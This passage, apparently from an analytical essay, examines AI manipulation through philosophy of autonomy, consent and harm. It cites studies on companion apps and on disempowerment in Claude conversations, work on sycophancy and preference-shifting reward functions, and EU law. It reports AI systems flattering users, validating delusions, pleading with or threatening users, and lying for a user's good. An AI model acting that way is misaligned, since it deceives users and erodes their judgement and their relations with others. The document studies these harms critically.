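Obstacles to cancelling are much harder to defend, because nothing makes them unavoidable. Sunstein discusses them under the name "sludge", meaning deliberate efforts to make an action more difficult than necessary so that fewer people choose it. De Freitas and colleagues mention several examples from earlier research:

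- opt-out buttons with labels such as "No, I like paying full price";
- platforms that let people delete an account only from a desktop browser;
- companies that keep users' data indefinitely.

Some obstacles are useful, such as a confirmation screen that can stop someone from accidentally deleting three years of messages. Even in the Jessie experiment, everyone was asked to confirm that they wanted to end the conversation. A reasonable test is whether a step helps people do what they came to do, and whether the company asks for similar care when they sign up. If a company asks people to confirm cancellations twice but never asks them to confirm purchases, the extra confirmations are probably not meant to prevent accidents.

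Reviewers don't always agree on when an obstacle becomes manipulative. *Playing Games with My Heart* (2026), an audit of AI companion apps, counted 100 cases of manipulative design in how the apps presented choices. The reviewers disagreed about eight of them, mostly over how far an app can go in seeking attention or money before it manipulates people. A theory of pressure would predict such borderline cases, since pressure comes in degrees.

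### What consent requires

Consent can make an otherwise wrong influence acceptable. Bezou-Vrakatseli and colleagues give the example of strenuous exercise, which differs from forced labour because the person has agreed to it. Similarly, a student who asks a study app to nag her every evening has little reason to object when it does.

For her consent to be valid, she must understand roughly what the app will do and be free to refuse. Medical ethicists commonly add that her agreement must not result from manipulation. Not every threat invalidates consent. In one of Kiener's examples, someone threatens to break a person's windows unless that person agrees to a contract. The threat is wrong, but it may not invalidate the person's consent if they had another way to escape the threat or could claim compensation for the windows.

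Accepting an app's terms of service is weak evidence of valid consent to influence. It shows someone wanted to use the app, not that they expected their companion to plead with them at bedtime. The terms may also be unclear. *Playing Games with My Heart* found that the app Hiwaifu told subscribers they would help improve its language models, without explaining what happened to people who didn't subscribe. Bezou-Vrakatseli and colleagues add that ordinary users may not be able to understand an AI system, and may have no comparable alternative if they refuse.

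People can withdraw even informed consent. A goodbye is about the clearest way a user can withdraw from a conversation, so agreeing to the terms months earlier doesn't permit a companion to plead with them to stay. A user who deliberately chose a jealous character for a role-play might be an exception. But the woman whose companion threatened suicide had picked a character from a book she hadn't read. He seemed a gentleman at first, and she didn't know that he had a mental illness in the book, so agreeing to a romance with him didn't mean she had agreed to threats.

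Lawmakers have relied heavily on disclosure. Twelve US states have passed laws on companion chatbots (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026, *What 12 State ‘Companion Bot’ Laws Demand of AI Providers*). Common themes include telling users that they are talking to an AI, protecting minors and responding to crises. Disclosure helps against deception, but the people who said a polite goodbye to Jessie already knew she was an AI. New York has since gone further for users under 18. A law signed in October 2026 restricts twelve categories of companion features for them, including simulated emotions and flattery, according to Brinsa (2026) in *New York Told Chatbots to Stop Pretending to Care*. Restricting features makes more sense for children than asking for their agreement, since they are less able to judge what they are agreeing to.

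### Influence that is hard to resist

People can fail to resist an influence even when they know about it and want to resist. The SHAPE list includes this as a separate objection. A warning may not be enough. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites earlier research in which people who recognised a manipulative design said that it influenced them anyway. Warnings can still help somewhat, as the DISARM experiment showed.

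Whether an influence reduces the target's responsibility depends on how hard it was to resist. Bezou-Vrakatseli and colleagues discuss the view that people can be responsible even if they had no alternative, as long as they had "guidance control", meaning control over the mechanism that steers their behaviour. On this view, someone who acts through a mechanism they can't resist isn't responsible for the consequences. In the free will debate, philosophers often say the same of people whose minds have been completely reprogrammed. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that few have explored whether ordinary manipulation has a similar effect on a smaller scale.

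Companion apps rarely put people under pressure they can't resist, so the pressure seems to be a partial excuse at most. How much it excuses also depends on what the person did. Kiener makes this point about coercion, where a threat to break your windows wouldn't excuse killing someone. If a man is late for work because his AI companion begged him to stay up, his manager might reasonably be more forgiving than if he had stayed up to watch films. A night nurse who left a patient unattended to comfort her companion would have much less of an excuse.

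Averages can hide the people who find an influence hardest to resist. *The AI Genie Phenomenon and Three Types of AI Chatbot Addiction* (2026) warns that companions exploit attachment and guilt to retain users, and that people prone to addictive behaviour are especially vulnerable. In the Jessie experiment, people stayed for an average of 63 seconds after the pretend force, but the standard deviation was 125 seconds, which suggests that many left almost immediately while a few stayed for several minutes. A company that wants to know whether its goodbyes are too hard to resist should ask the users who stay longest whether they wanted to stay.

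## Ask whether the person still governs their own choices

People have autonomy when they govern their own choices by values and reasons they accept as theirs. The word first became prominent in ancient Greece as a description of self-governing city-states, according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Autonomy*. A person's loss of autonomy is often harder to trace than a city's, because people whose wants have changed often can't tell whether anyone else was responsible. For example, the heaviest users of a companion app may sincerely say they want to stay, but that is less reassuring if the app helped create the want.

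### Two views of autonomy

Harry Frankfurt and Gerald Dworkin argued that whether people govern themselves depends on their attitudes to their own motives. People want things, and they also have views about which of their wants should move them. Frankfurt's best-known example compares two addicts who crave a drug. One wishes the craving would go away, while the other is glad to have it. Only the unwilling addict acts on a motive he rejects. A woman who opens a video app every night and wishes she didn't is in a milder version of his position. On this view, a recommender that strengthens her habit makes her less autonomous, even if nothing is hidden from her.

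But an influence can also produce the approval. Cyr (2018) explains in *Carving a Life from Legacy* that Frankfurt's account makes freedom depend only on a person's psychological structure when they act. Critics object that a manipulated person could have the right structure. An app that made the woman watch all night and also made her approve of watching would pass Frankfurt's test. Dworkin tried to avoid this by requiring that the approval not itself come from manipulation or deception. His theory then needs a separate account of manipulation, which is a problem for an investigator who hoped to use autonomy to explain what is wrong with manipulation.

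Other philosophers think people are autonomous if they can recognise reasons and respond to them. They can revise a belief when the evidence changes, compare their options with what they value, and act on the result. An influence damages this ability if it leaves someone worse at noticing good reasons or acting on them. For example, a man might learn from his feed to treat every correction as an enemy's trick. He may fully approve of his new suspicion, so Frankfurt's test would miss the problem, but evidence is now less likely to change his mind. It is hard to decide what counts as a good reason, which is also a problem for the accounts of manipulation as damage to reasoning.

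Joseph Raz's description of manipulation fits both views. He thought that manipulation, unlike coercion, doesn't interfere with a person's options but "perverts the way that person reaches decisions, forms preferences, or adopts goals". A gym app that makes members phone to cancel interferes with their options. If it instead sent them subtly unflattering pictures of themselves, they could cancel as easily as before, but the app would have tampered with how they decide whether to cancel.

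A case of Rudinow's shows that Raz's contrast isn't exact. A malingerer who wants a bed in a psychiatric ward convinces a police officer that he is about to kill himself. The psychiatrist knows he is faking, but her hospital's rules force her to admit him at the officer's request. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy accepts that he has manipulated her, though her reasoning is sound and he changed only her situation. An investigator who looked only at people's states of mind would miss this kind of influence.

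### Buss's objection

The most familiar objection to manipulation is that it fails to respect autonomy. *Evaluating Manipulation* (Sunstein, 2025) presents this as the Kantian case. Sarah Buss argued in 2005 that the wrongness of manipulation has little to do with the value of autonomy, partly because a manipulator usually needs the target to make a choice.

In *Manipulation and liability to defensive harm*, Renzo (2021) describes a case in which Al gives Bianca overwhelming but false evidence that Clint is about to set off a bomb, and she decides to attack Clint to save the people nearby. In one variation, an optical illusion misleads her instead. In another, Al makes an honest mistake. In all three cases, Bianca makes up her own mind on the evidence she has. If the illusion leaves her autonomy intact, it is hard to see how Al's lie could remove it.

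Buss also denies that an autonomous person would reject all manipulation. She calls manipulation and deception "often quite benign and even valuable", and her main example is romance. A man trying to win a woman's love may hide his nerves or pretend to run into her by chance, and she may be delighted when she finds out years later.

One reply to the Bianca case is to separate the damage from the wrong. A walker who trips and a walker who is pushed may both break a leg, but only the second has a complaint against anyone. Similarly, the illusion and the lie may both reduce Bianca's autonomy, if autonomy includes being able to achieve the ends she has chosen, because she wanted to protect innocent people and attacked one instead. The drawback is that on such a broad view, a misprinted bus timetable also reduces people's autonomy a little, so an investigator who finds a loss of autonomy still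 has to show that someone wrongfully caused it. Theories that focus on the manipulator have difficulty with cases that have natural causes, which De Marco and Cyr call the typical problem cases for such views.

Defenders of autonomy can answer the romance example by saying that manipulation isn't wrongful if autonomous people would accept it. But *Sexual liberalism and seduction* argues from autonomy that there is always a presumption against some kinds of seduction, even when they involve no force or fraud and nobody is in desperate circumstances.

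What is acceptable in romance is also a doubtful guide to what is acceptable in software. Patricia Greenspan suggests that autonomy is less central in small-scale personal relationships, though it still limits what people may do in them. Two people who flirt both take a risk, and each can use the same tactics on the other. The company behind a companion app has no feelings at stake in its users' romances, and it may be running millions of them at once.

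Buss is right that manipulated people usually make choices, so it would be inaccurate to report that an app's users "had no choice" when the app misled them or wore them down. Cohen argues in *How to Think about the Basic Moral Status of Manipulation* that some manipulation involves no disrespect for autonomy at all. If so, an investigator can't infer from manipulation alone that people lost autonomy and has to check whether they did.

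### Using a person's own agency

Renzo agrees with Buss that manipulated people still exercise their agency, but he thinks this is exactly what makes manipulation wrong. A manipulator uses his victim's judgement, unlike someone who knocks a man unconscious to stop him from voting. In Renzo's example from Mark Twain, Tom Sawyer pretends to enjoy painting a fence so that his friends, deliberating for themselves, will decide to spend the afternoon painting it for him.

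Renzo considers this a special way of treating people as a means, which Kant prohibited. The manipulator uses someone's capacity to respond to reasons for his own ends. This explains why people who discover they were manipulated are often angry at themselves as well as at the manipulator, since they remember making the decision. It also fits the case of the woman whose language app flattered her about her talent, because the flattery depended on her weighing that talent against the price.

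Manipulation for the target's own good is a harder case, because it seems to serve the target's ends rather than the manipulator's. The encyclopedia describes a woman who has decided to leave an abusive partner but is tempted to go back, and a friend who uses a manipulative tactic to stop her. Renzo replies that the friend is still imposing an end on her, because although he aims at her happiness, he doesn't treat her as free to decide whether and how to pursue her own goals.

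This is a good answer if the friend acts on his own initiative. It is less convincing if she told him months ago to say whatever it took to keep her away. In that case she chose both the goal and the method, so it is unclear what he imposes on her. A recovering gambler who sets up an assistant to frighten him off betting sites is in much the same position. Renzo could say that advance permission removes the wrong, but then the theory depends heavily on the user's consent. Even without permission, the wrong may be small compared with the harm of returning to an abuser. The friend should still try reminding her why she left before he tries anything worse.

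Renzo's account also has a gap that matters for software. His 2021 paper distinguishes three things a manipulator can change:

- the circumstances, as when an army puts civilians in front of its soldiers so that the enemy has a reason not to shoot;
- a person's values and goals, as when recruiters brainwash child soldiers;
- a person's view of what their existing values and circumstances call for, as when Al lies to Bianca.

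The paper's account covers only the last of these. A recommender system that gradually changes what its users enjoy belongs with the changes to values and goals, though it is far milder than brainwashing.

### When a system changes what people want

A hypothetical news app can show a reader either varied news or stories chosen to outrage her. The table rates the value of each to her out of ten, judged by her current tastes and by the tastes she would develop from regularly reading the outrage stories.

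| | Varied news | Outrage |
|---|---|---|
| By her old tastes | 6 | 4 |
| By the tastes that outrage creates | 6 | 9 |

The app should show her varied news if we judge by her old tastes, but outrage if we judge by her new ones. A company survey in which readers are happier than ever would be a weak defence of showing her outrage, because any system that can make people love what it shows them could produce the same result.

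Her old tastes are not a safe standard either, because judging by old tastes would condemn much of education. A teenager might give opera 4 out of 10 today but 9 after a year of listening, while pop music stays at 6. These are the same numbers as in the outrage example, but hardly anyone would think the aunt who took him to the opera had wronged him.

Combining the standards doesn't help much. If the app may switch her to outrage only when outrage scores higher by both sets of tastes, it will stay with varied news, but the same rule would keep the teenager away from opera. If it averages the scores, outrage comes out ahead, 6.5 to 6, and there is no obvious reason to give the two sets of tastes equal weight. Comparing her with how she would have changed naturally doesn't work either because, as noted earlier, natural change can be bad.

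The numbers don't show how the tastes changed or what the person thinks about the change. Frankfurt's idea helps here because people have views about which tastes they would like to acquire. A teenager who rates opera a 4 may still want to learn to like it, whereas few people set out to become angrier about the news. On the reasons view, we might ask whether the new taste depends on anything the person has learned to notice. The opera lover can probably say what he now hears in the music. If the reader stays just as angry when a story turns out to be false, the anger isn't a response to the news.

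These questions won't settle every case. Some of the best changes are ones the person didn't want beforehand, as when a bigot comes to like his new neighbours. *Empowerment, corrigibility, etc. are simple abstractions (of a messed-up ontology)*, a forum post about AI safety, argues that human goals are so unsettled and easy to change that it is very hard to draw a principled line between counsel and brainwashing, and calls the problem unsolved.

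An investigator's own tastes can also bias their judgment. When the economists George Akerlof and Robert Shiller described several sales practices as manipulative, Sarah Skwire accused them of contempt for the decisions of people poorer than themselves. Whether or not she was fair to them, people can easily see manipulation in a preference they don't share. An investigator who dislikes angry news, for example, may overlook that some people like it for reasons of their own.

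Carroll and others have built a mathematical framework for cases like the reader's, in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024). Engineers often describe an AI's decisions with a Markov decision process, which consists of the possible situations *S*, the available actions *A*, the probabilities *T* of moving from one situation to another, and a reward function *R* that scores each move. The standard version has only one reward function, as if people's preferences never changed. Carroll and others replace it with a family of them:

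$$M = \langle S, \Theta, A, T, R_\theta \rangle$$

Here *Θ* is the set of preferences a person might have, and each member *θ* has its own reward function, so the same event can have several scores. Showing the reader an outrageous story scores 4 when *θ* is her old tastes and 9 when *θ* is her new ones. The system's actions can also influence which *θ* she has.

We can use the framework to work out what a system would do. Suppose one day of outrage is enough to change the reader's tastes, and the system tries to maximise the sum of her daily scores. Over ten days, varied news scores 60. Outrage scores 4 on the first day and 9 on each of the others, for a total of 85. By her old tastes, those ten days of outrage would score only 40. A system that looks one day ahead would choose varied news, by 6 to 4, but one that looks just two days ahead would choose outrage, by 13 to 12.

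Carroll and others show that existing methods of training AI to do what people want may systematically reward this kind of questionable influence. They present their framework as a first step. It doesn't determine which *θ* should count, but it makes developers notice that they are choosing one, which they could overlook if they simply assumed that preferences are fixed.

### Disempowerment in real conversations

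In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) looked for such losses in ordinary use of Claude, the chatbot made by Anthropic, where Sharma and McCain worked. They consider people "situationally disempowered" to the extent that their beliefs are inaccurate, their value judgements aren't authentic to their values, or their actions don't fit those values. The definition draws on both views of autonomy, since it covers the accuracy of people's beliefs as well as their relation to their own values.

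A transcript seldom shows what someone's real values are, so the researchers mainly measured the potential for disempowerment. They graded it in three categories, each on a scale from none to severe.

| Category | What they looked for | Example of a severe case | Most common form |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reality distortion | The AI could give the user false beliefs | It confirms a delusion about a government plot | Agreeing emphatically with the user's own claims |
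| Value judgement distortion | The user hands moral judgements to the AI | The user trusts only the AI's ethical guidance | Passing judgement on someone's character |
| Action distortion | The user hands over decisions or actions that involve their values | The user outsources many decisions in different parts of life | Writing complete scripts for the user to send or follow |

The sample was 1.5 million consumer conversations from one week in December 2025. One Claude model screened out irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones, and a stronger one graded the rest. Severe reality distortion potential was the most common of the severe categories, at 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. The rates for the other two were between one in 10,000 and one in 1,000. The researchers estimate that a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 with severe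 reality distortion potential.

The rates varied widely by subject. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential of some kind, compared with about 5% for health and under 1% for software development, which made up about 40% of all use. Such potential was also more common when users were vulnerable, emotionally attached to the AI, dependent on it, or inclined to treat it as an authority. About one conversation in 300 showed signs of severe vulnerability.

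The researchers also looked for signs that the potential had become real. They found people acting on false beliefs in 0.048% of conversations and acting against their own values in 0.018%. These are probably underestimates, because someone who regrets taking a chatbot's advice may never tell it.

The two groups show how the theories of autonomy differ. Some people sent a partner or relative a message that Claude had drafted, then felt that "it wasn't me". They disowned what they had done, much as Frankfurt's unwilling addict disowns his craving. But most of those who acted on conspiracy theories that Claude had validated went on believing them. Because they endorsed their new beliefs, we would miss the problem if we tested only for endorsement. We would find it by testing whether they responded to reasons, since in the severe cases users had built theories in which any evidence counted as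 confirmation.

The study can't show how much of this Claude caused, because users typically came with a suspicion and asked for confirmation, and there was no baseline for comparison. It covers only one company's product, and it would miss a slow change over months because it looks at each conversation in isolation. The grading was imperfect. It usually came within one level of human ratings, but it counted some users who had ordered the AI to call them "Master" as submitting to the AI's authority. The rates are best read as rough orders of magnitude.

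The researchers also examined a separate sample of more than 500,000 conversations that users chose to rate with a thumbs up or down between late 2024 and late 2025. In all three categories, conversations with moderate or severe potential received a higher share of thumbs up than average. So did conversations in which people had adopted false beliefs. Ratings were well below average only when people showed signs of having acted against their values or accepted judgements that weren't really theirs, and those signs often included regret.

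The ratings suggest that approval is poor evidence of autonomy. A person who has just adopted a false belief rates the conversation in light of that belief, just as the news reader judges outrage by tastes she acquired from it. However, people who rate chats are not typical users, and nobody tested how the same people would have rated a more cautious reply.

The share of rated conversations with moderate or severe potential also rose over the period, particularly from about June 2025. Sharma and colleagues can't say why. Claude, the people who rate it, or their willingness to confide in it may have changed.

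The researchers then tested a preference model, a program that predicts which replies people will prefer and that developers use in training. They used 360 invented prompts designed to elicit disempowering replies from Claude. Choosing the replies that the preference model scored highest didn't much change how common disempowering replies were. Training with such a model evidently doesn't remove the problem by itself.

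### Relying on an AI by choice

Some people hand decisions to an AI on purpose, and this doesn't always seem to be a loss of autonomy. Sharma and colleagues agree that deferring to an AI is often harmless, as is losing a skill. People who use GPS can rarely navigate by the stars, but they still get where they want to go. Sharma and colleagues think a lost skill matters if people need it to see their situation accurately, to judge what is important to them, or to act on that judgement.

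A woman who lets an assistant plan her meals because cooking bores her gives up very little control. She chose the arrangement and still approves of it, so on Frankfurt's view she should count as governing her own choices. The reasons view sensibly also requires that she would notice if the plan stopped suiting her and would change it. If the meals made her ill and she kept eating them because she believed the assistant knew best, her original choice would do little to show that she still governed what she ate.

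Even heavy dependence can sometimes support autonomy. One of the study's summaries of severe dependency describes people who asked an AI whether to shower or eat first and felt that their brains couldn't "hold structure alone". Some of them may be in serious trouble. But for someone whose disability makes it hard to put tasks in order, the AI could be an assistive tool, like a hearing aid, that helps her get to a job she values. She should have a backup in case the service fails or she hits a message limit, but needing the tool doesn't mean she has lost control of her choices.

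Handing over judgements about what matters is riskier. A man might ask a chatbot every evening whether he or his wife was right in an argument. He chose to do this, and the answers may be fair. But people learn what they care about partly by working through such arguments themselves. After a year without that practice, he may no longer know his own values well enough to tell whether the chatbot's answers fit them. In the study, users rarely pushed back against the AI's moral verdicts, though they may simply have agreed with them.

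An assistant doesn't have to refuse such questions. It could ask the man what he thinks before giving a view, and point out that it has heard only one side. Researchers could test whether heavy reliance weakens people's judgement, using volunteers who agree beforehand to receive some advice that conflicts with their stated values. If the heaviest users reject that advice as often as everyone else, they have probably kept control of the decisions they delegate.

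## Identify the harm and ask whether a wrong requires it

The woman who moved her savings into a risky fund after talking to a chatbot may have thought hard about the decision and may still stand by it. If the fund collapses, her brother can make a different complaint, that the chatbot left her poorer.

On the comparative account of harm, an act harms someone if they would have been better off without it. If *W* stands for how well off the person is, the size of the harm is

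$$\text{harm} = W_{\text{without the act}} - W_{\text{with the act}}$$

Suppose the woman invested £40,000, which has shrunk to £28,000 but would have grown to £41,000 in her old account. The chatbot has cost her £13,000, not just the £12,000 her investment fell. If she would otherwise have picked a fund that fell to £25,000, the chatbot left her £3,000 better off, even though she lost money. If her fund doubles, the chatbot hasn't harmed her, though it may have exposed her to a reckless risk. An investigator should report that risk separately, because many other customers may have had the same advice and worse luck.

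The account also works fairly well for health. A surgeon's cut hurts, but the patient would have been worse off with an untreated broken leg, so the operation doesn't harm her overall. It is harder to apply to relationships, because some are better ended. If an assistant drafts the message that ends a friendship, the investigator needs some idea of how the friendship would have gone otherwise. Knowledge is harder still, because someone who believes a chatbot's false story about a medieval king may never act on it or feel any different. If so, she is worse off only if knowing the truth is good for her in itself, which philosophers dispute.

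### Where the comparison strains

Suppose a sales bot tricks a man into paying £60 for a useless supplement, and a rival's bot would have sold him the same thing an hour later. He would have lost the £60 either way, so on the comparative account the first bot did not harm him. That seems wrong, and every company in a bad industry could use the same excuse. Comparing his situation with a world that contains neither bot would avoid this result, but it would no longer isolate the effect of the first company's act. It seems better to admit that the first company may not have left him worse off, and to object that it took his money by a trick.

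A different problem arises when the influence changes the standard by which someone judges their own life. Imagine a man whose AI career coach gradually teaches him to measure his weeks by what he produced. After two years he earns more, rarely sees his friends and doesn't miss them. Whether the coach harmed him depends on what makes a life go well:

- If what matters is how he feels, he may be better off.
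- If what matters is getting what he wants, the answer depends on whether his old or new wants count, the same problem as with the reader who learned to enjoy outrage.
- If friendship is good for people whether or not they want it, he has lost something.

Bezou-Vrakatseli and colleagues acknowledge that harm is especially hard to define when an influence changes people's preferences. An investigator can at least report the changes in the affected person's income, friendships and mood separately, so that readers can see which judgement depends on which theory.

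### Harm to other people and to institutions

An AI's influence can harm people other than the person who talks to it. If a chatbot persuades a landlord that a tenant is a fraudster, the tenant may lose her home without ever having used the chatbot. The landlord's consent to the conversation can't excuse that harm, because he can't accept the risk on her behalf.

Influence can also harm shared institutions. Suppose a campaign group uses AI to send a council 4,000 letters from invented residents about a library closure, and the council stops trusting letters. Each real resident loses very little, and no single fake letter made the difference, but the town has lost a way of being heard. The comparison has to cover the whole practice, because almost no harm would show up if it covered only one letter.

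Philosophers call harms to people as sources of knowledge epistemic injustice. Bezou-Vrakatseli and colleagues describe two kinds. In testimonial injustice, others discredit someone as a source of knowledge. In hermeneutic injustice, people can't make sense of their own experience because they lack a shared vocabulary or framework for it. Before the term "sexual harassment" existed, women who experienced it had trouble explaining to others, and sometimes to themselves, what was wrong.

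A housing department might use a language model to sort tenants' complaints by credibility. If the model gives lower scores to complaints in broken English, officials will doubt a tenant who accurately reports mould in her bedroom. A prejudiced official could also doubt her, but if thirty councils buy the same model, she will face the same doubt in every one of those areas. The second variety could arise if a popular assistant always matched people's descriptions of a poorly understood illness to the nearest familiar diagnosis. People with the illness might then never find each other or develop a better name for it.

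Bezou-Vrakatseli and colleagues say this could happen if a system is heavily used and systematically favours some perspectives. The tenant's loss should be fairly easy to test for by submitting the same complaint in different styles of English. The patients' loss is much harder to measure, because nobody knows what words they would have found without the assistant.

### Flattering advice about quarrels

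People often ask chatbots about their quarrels with others, so a flattering reply could hurt someone outside the conversation. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) first measured how often 11 language models excessively affirmed a user's actions, views or self-image, which they call social sycophancy. When asked for general advice, the models endorsed what the user had done or planned to do 48% more often than human advisers did. On 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly, the models sided with the poster 51% of the time. The researchers had picked only posts where the forum judged against the poster, so the human figure was zero by design. The models also endorsed 47% of a set of statements about harmful acts, such as forging a supervisor's signature.

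These rates go out of date quickly. The tests ran from March to August 2025, according to the 2025 preprint by Cheng, Lee and colleagues, and developers have since replaced most of the models. The researchers' three experiments on people should stay relevant longer, because they tested how people respond to flattery, whichever model it comes from.

In the first two experiments, participants imagined being the poster in one of four quarrels where the forum had blamed the poster, then read a reply that endorsed or criticised the poster's behaviour. The first experiment also varied whether the reply sounded warm or machine-like, and the second varied whether participants thought it came from a person or an AI. In the third, participants recalled a real conflict of their own, for example about excluding someone, and discussed it with a version of GPT-4o for eight rounds. All participants then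 rated how far they were in the right and how willing they were to apologise, improve the situation or change their behaviour. The table shows the average difference in ratings between the flattering and critical replies, on scales from 1 to 7.

| Experiment | Participants | Belief in being right | Willingness to repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined quarrel, warm or machine-like reply | 804 | +2.04 | −1.45 |
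| Imagined quarrel, reply labelled human or AI | 801 | +1.53 | −1.03 |
| Own quarrel, live chat | 800 | +1.04 | −0.49 |

All the differences were statistically significant. Participants also wrote letters to the other person, and 75% of those who had received criticism apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had received flattery. Neither the warmth of the reply nor whether it was labelled as written by an AI significantly affected people's judgements of the quarrel, although they trusted a reply less when they thought an AI had written it.

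People also preferred the flattering AI. They rated its replies as 9% to 15% better and trusted it more, and in the first and third experiments they were 13% more willing to use it again. Many called it "objective" or "fair". A company that relied on these ratings would keep the flattery without hearing from the person who never received an apology.

It is less clear that the flattery harmed anyone on the comparative account, because the experiments had no neutral condition. In the live chat, the researchers instructed one model to treat the user's actions as justified and the other to treat them as "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable". Part of the gap may therefore exist because the critical model made people too contrite. Cheng and colleagues say they left out neutral replies because people often read them as approval. That is a fair reason, but we still can't tell from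 the experiments what participants would have thought if they had talked to nobody.

The imagined quarrels are better evidence of distorted judgement than the real ones, because a crowd had already found the poster at fault. Nobody had judged the real conflicts, and some participants may have been right not to apologise. The studies also measured intentions, so they don't show how many friendships suffered.

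The flattering replies were also less likely to mention the other person or consider their point of view, which may explain how the damage occurs. This resembles testimonial injustice, though the model leaves the absent friend out rather than discrediting them. A developer could try to correct this by having the assistant ask how the friend would describe the quarrel, which it can do without deciding who was right.

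### Manipulation that does people good

Suppose a man keeps ignoring a changing mole. His health assistant tells him, falsely, that his daughter has been crying about it. He feels so guilty that he sees a doctor, who removes an early melanoma. He is better off by any reasonable standard, including his own.

The company behind the assistant still seems to owe him an explanation. If the assistant had described the warning signs and he had gone to the doctor, there would be nothing to explain. His health is the same in both versions, so harm to his health can't explain the difference. Saving his life may justify the lie, but an act needs a justification only if there is some reason against it.

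Defenders of a harm-only view can point to less obvious harms, such as his needless worry about his daughter and his loss of trust if he finds out. These harms are real but small compared with a melanoma, and the objection seems to remain even if he never finds out.

A better reply considers manipulation as a policy. Sunstein argues that manipulation is wrong on welfarist grounds (judging by how well people's lives go) as well as Kantian ones. Manipulators substitute their own choices for those of the person affected, who usually has important information they lack. A company that regularly manipulates users for their own good will therefore often misjudge what is good for them. This argument gives much less reason to object when the manipulator does know better, as the assistant did about the mole. But the lie about the daughter still seems objectionable in that case.

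A harm-only theorist might instead widen the definition of harm. Bezou-Vrakatseli and colleagues discuss some definitions, based on John Stuart Mill's harm principle, that treat interference with someone's liberty as harm. By that definition the lie may well have harmed the man, but only because the definition now includes the thing in dispute. Readers of a report that he was "harmed" could no longer tell whether he was worse off.

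It seems that manipulation can be wrong because of how it treats people, even if it improves their lives. Philosophers who value agency mainly because it helps people achieve their goals will find less to object to in the mole case.

Harm still matters on either view. The same lie about the daughter would be much worse if it persuaded the man to abandon chemotherapy than if it persuaded him to buy a £10 cream. Harm can also be the only objection, as when an assistant carelessly tells someone the wrong dose of a medicine without tricking or pressuring them.

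### What the EU prohibits

Article 5(1)(a) of the European Union's AI Act prohibits some manipulative AI, but only if it causes significant harm or is reasonably likely to. This rule is much narrower than one requiring a justification for every guilt trip, which would be hard to enforce. The ban has applied since 2 February 2025, according to *Prohibited practices*, a page by the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur.

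The table breaks the Act's adopted wording in *Chapter II* into its conditions and applies them to two invented cases. In one, a chatbot poses as a retired man's bank and persuades him to move his pension to a failing fund. In the other, an assistant flatters someone about a quarrel with a friend.

| Condition | Fake bank | Flattering assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Someone places an AI system on the market, puts it into service or uses it | Yes | Yes |
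| It uses subliminal techniques, or purposefully manipulative or deceptive ones | Yes, it poses as his bank | Debatable |
| The objective or effect is to materially distort behaviour by appreciably impairing people's ability to make an informed decision | Yes, he is wrong about who is advising him | Possibly, if it hides the friend's side |
| This causes them to take a decision they would not otherwise have taken | Yes, if he would have left his pension alone | Possibly, if they would have apologised |
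| The decision causes, or is reasonably likely to cause, significant harm to them, another person or a group | Yes | Probably not in most quarrels |

Arthur Cox's *The EU Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices* explains that a system must meet every condition to be banned, so the ban probably wouldn't cover the flattering assistant. It probably wouldn't cover the health assistant that lied about the daughter either, because the decision it caused was good for the man.

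The Future of Privacy Forum reports in *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* that the European Commission's first version of the rule covered only subliminal techniques, and that the European Parliament sought to add manipulative and deceptive ones. The forum also interprets the final ban as applying even without any intention to manipulate, despite the word "purposefully".

The Commission published non-binding guidelines in February 2025. The law firm Wiggin reports that their examples of potentially prohibited systems include chatbots that impersonate others. The guidelines also treat dark patterns (interface designs that trick or pressure users) as an example of manipulative or deceptive techniques where significant harm is likely, according to Privacy World's *The European Commission's Guidance on Prohibited AI Practices* (2025). On causation, the guidelines require a plausible or reasonably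 likely link between the technique and the distorted behaviour. This standard is sensible because such a link is easier to prove than what a particular person would otherwise have done, which we can rarely know.

The Act's *Recital 5* (2024) mentions physical, psychological, societal and economic harm. Article 5(1)(a) also protects third parties, so a company couldn't defend the chatbot that misled the landlord by pointing out that only the tenant suffered. The article is harder to apply to institutional damage, because it requires significant harm to a person or a group, and the residents in the library case each lost only a little.

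Providers have duties before any harm occurs. The *EU Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices Established by the AI Act* call for the provider of a general-purpose chatbot to take proportionate precautions before release, such as technical safeguards and user controls. National market surveillance authorities enforce the ban on their own initiative or after a complaint, and anyone with grounds to suspect a violation can complain. Fines can reach €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

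The guidelines give the size of these fines as one reason to interpret the prohibitions narrowly. They also note that an AI practice outside the bans may still break other laws, such as those on consumer or data protection. A company that passes the Article 5 test has therefore shown only that it avoided one of the Act's most serious offences. The EU added two prohibitions to the Act in July 2026, according to *The 47 recitals of the Digital Omnibus on AI*.

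### Sunstein's right against manipulation

In the Guardian's *Why we need a right not to be manipulated* (2025), Sunstein instead proposes a moral right that defines manipulation broadly and a legal right that covers only the worst cases, the blatant tricks that are hardest to justify and most likely to do real harm. In such cases, people commit themselves to terms without realising it, and they wouldn't have agreed if they had fully understood the terms. He would ban hidden fees, and he would also ban billing people on terms they never actively accepted, unless they clearly would have accepted them if asked.

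Sunstein limits the legal right because a broad one could be vague and forbid too much. He suggests starting with specific practices and treating the worst manipulation as a form of theft, which doesn't have to involve a large sum. If an AI sales assistant quietly enrols a million people in a £6 plan they don't want, no customer suffers much, so the requirement of significant harm in the EU's Article 5 could be hard to meet. Under Sunstein's right, each customer would have a claim because they never agreed to pay.

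The comparison works less well when an influence takes nothing that belongs to the person. Sunstein says manipulators can take people's attention as well as their money. That might cover a companion app that baits users into staying, but it hardly covers the flattering assistant, whose user wanted and enjoyed the conversation, or the friend who is still waiting for an apology.

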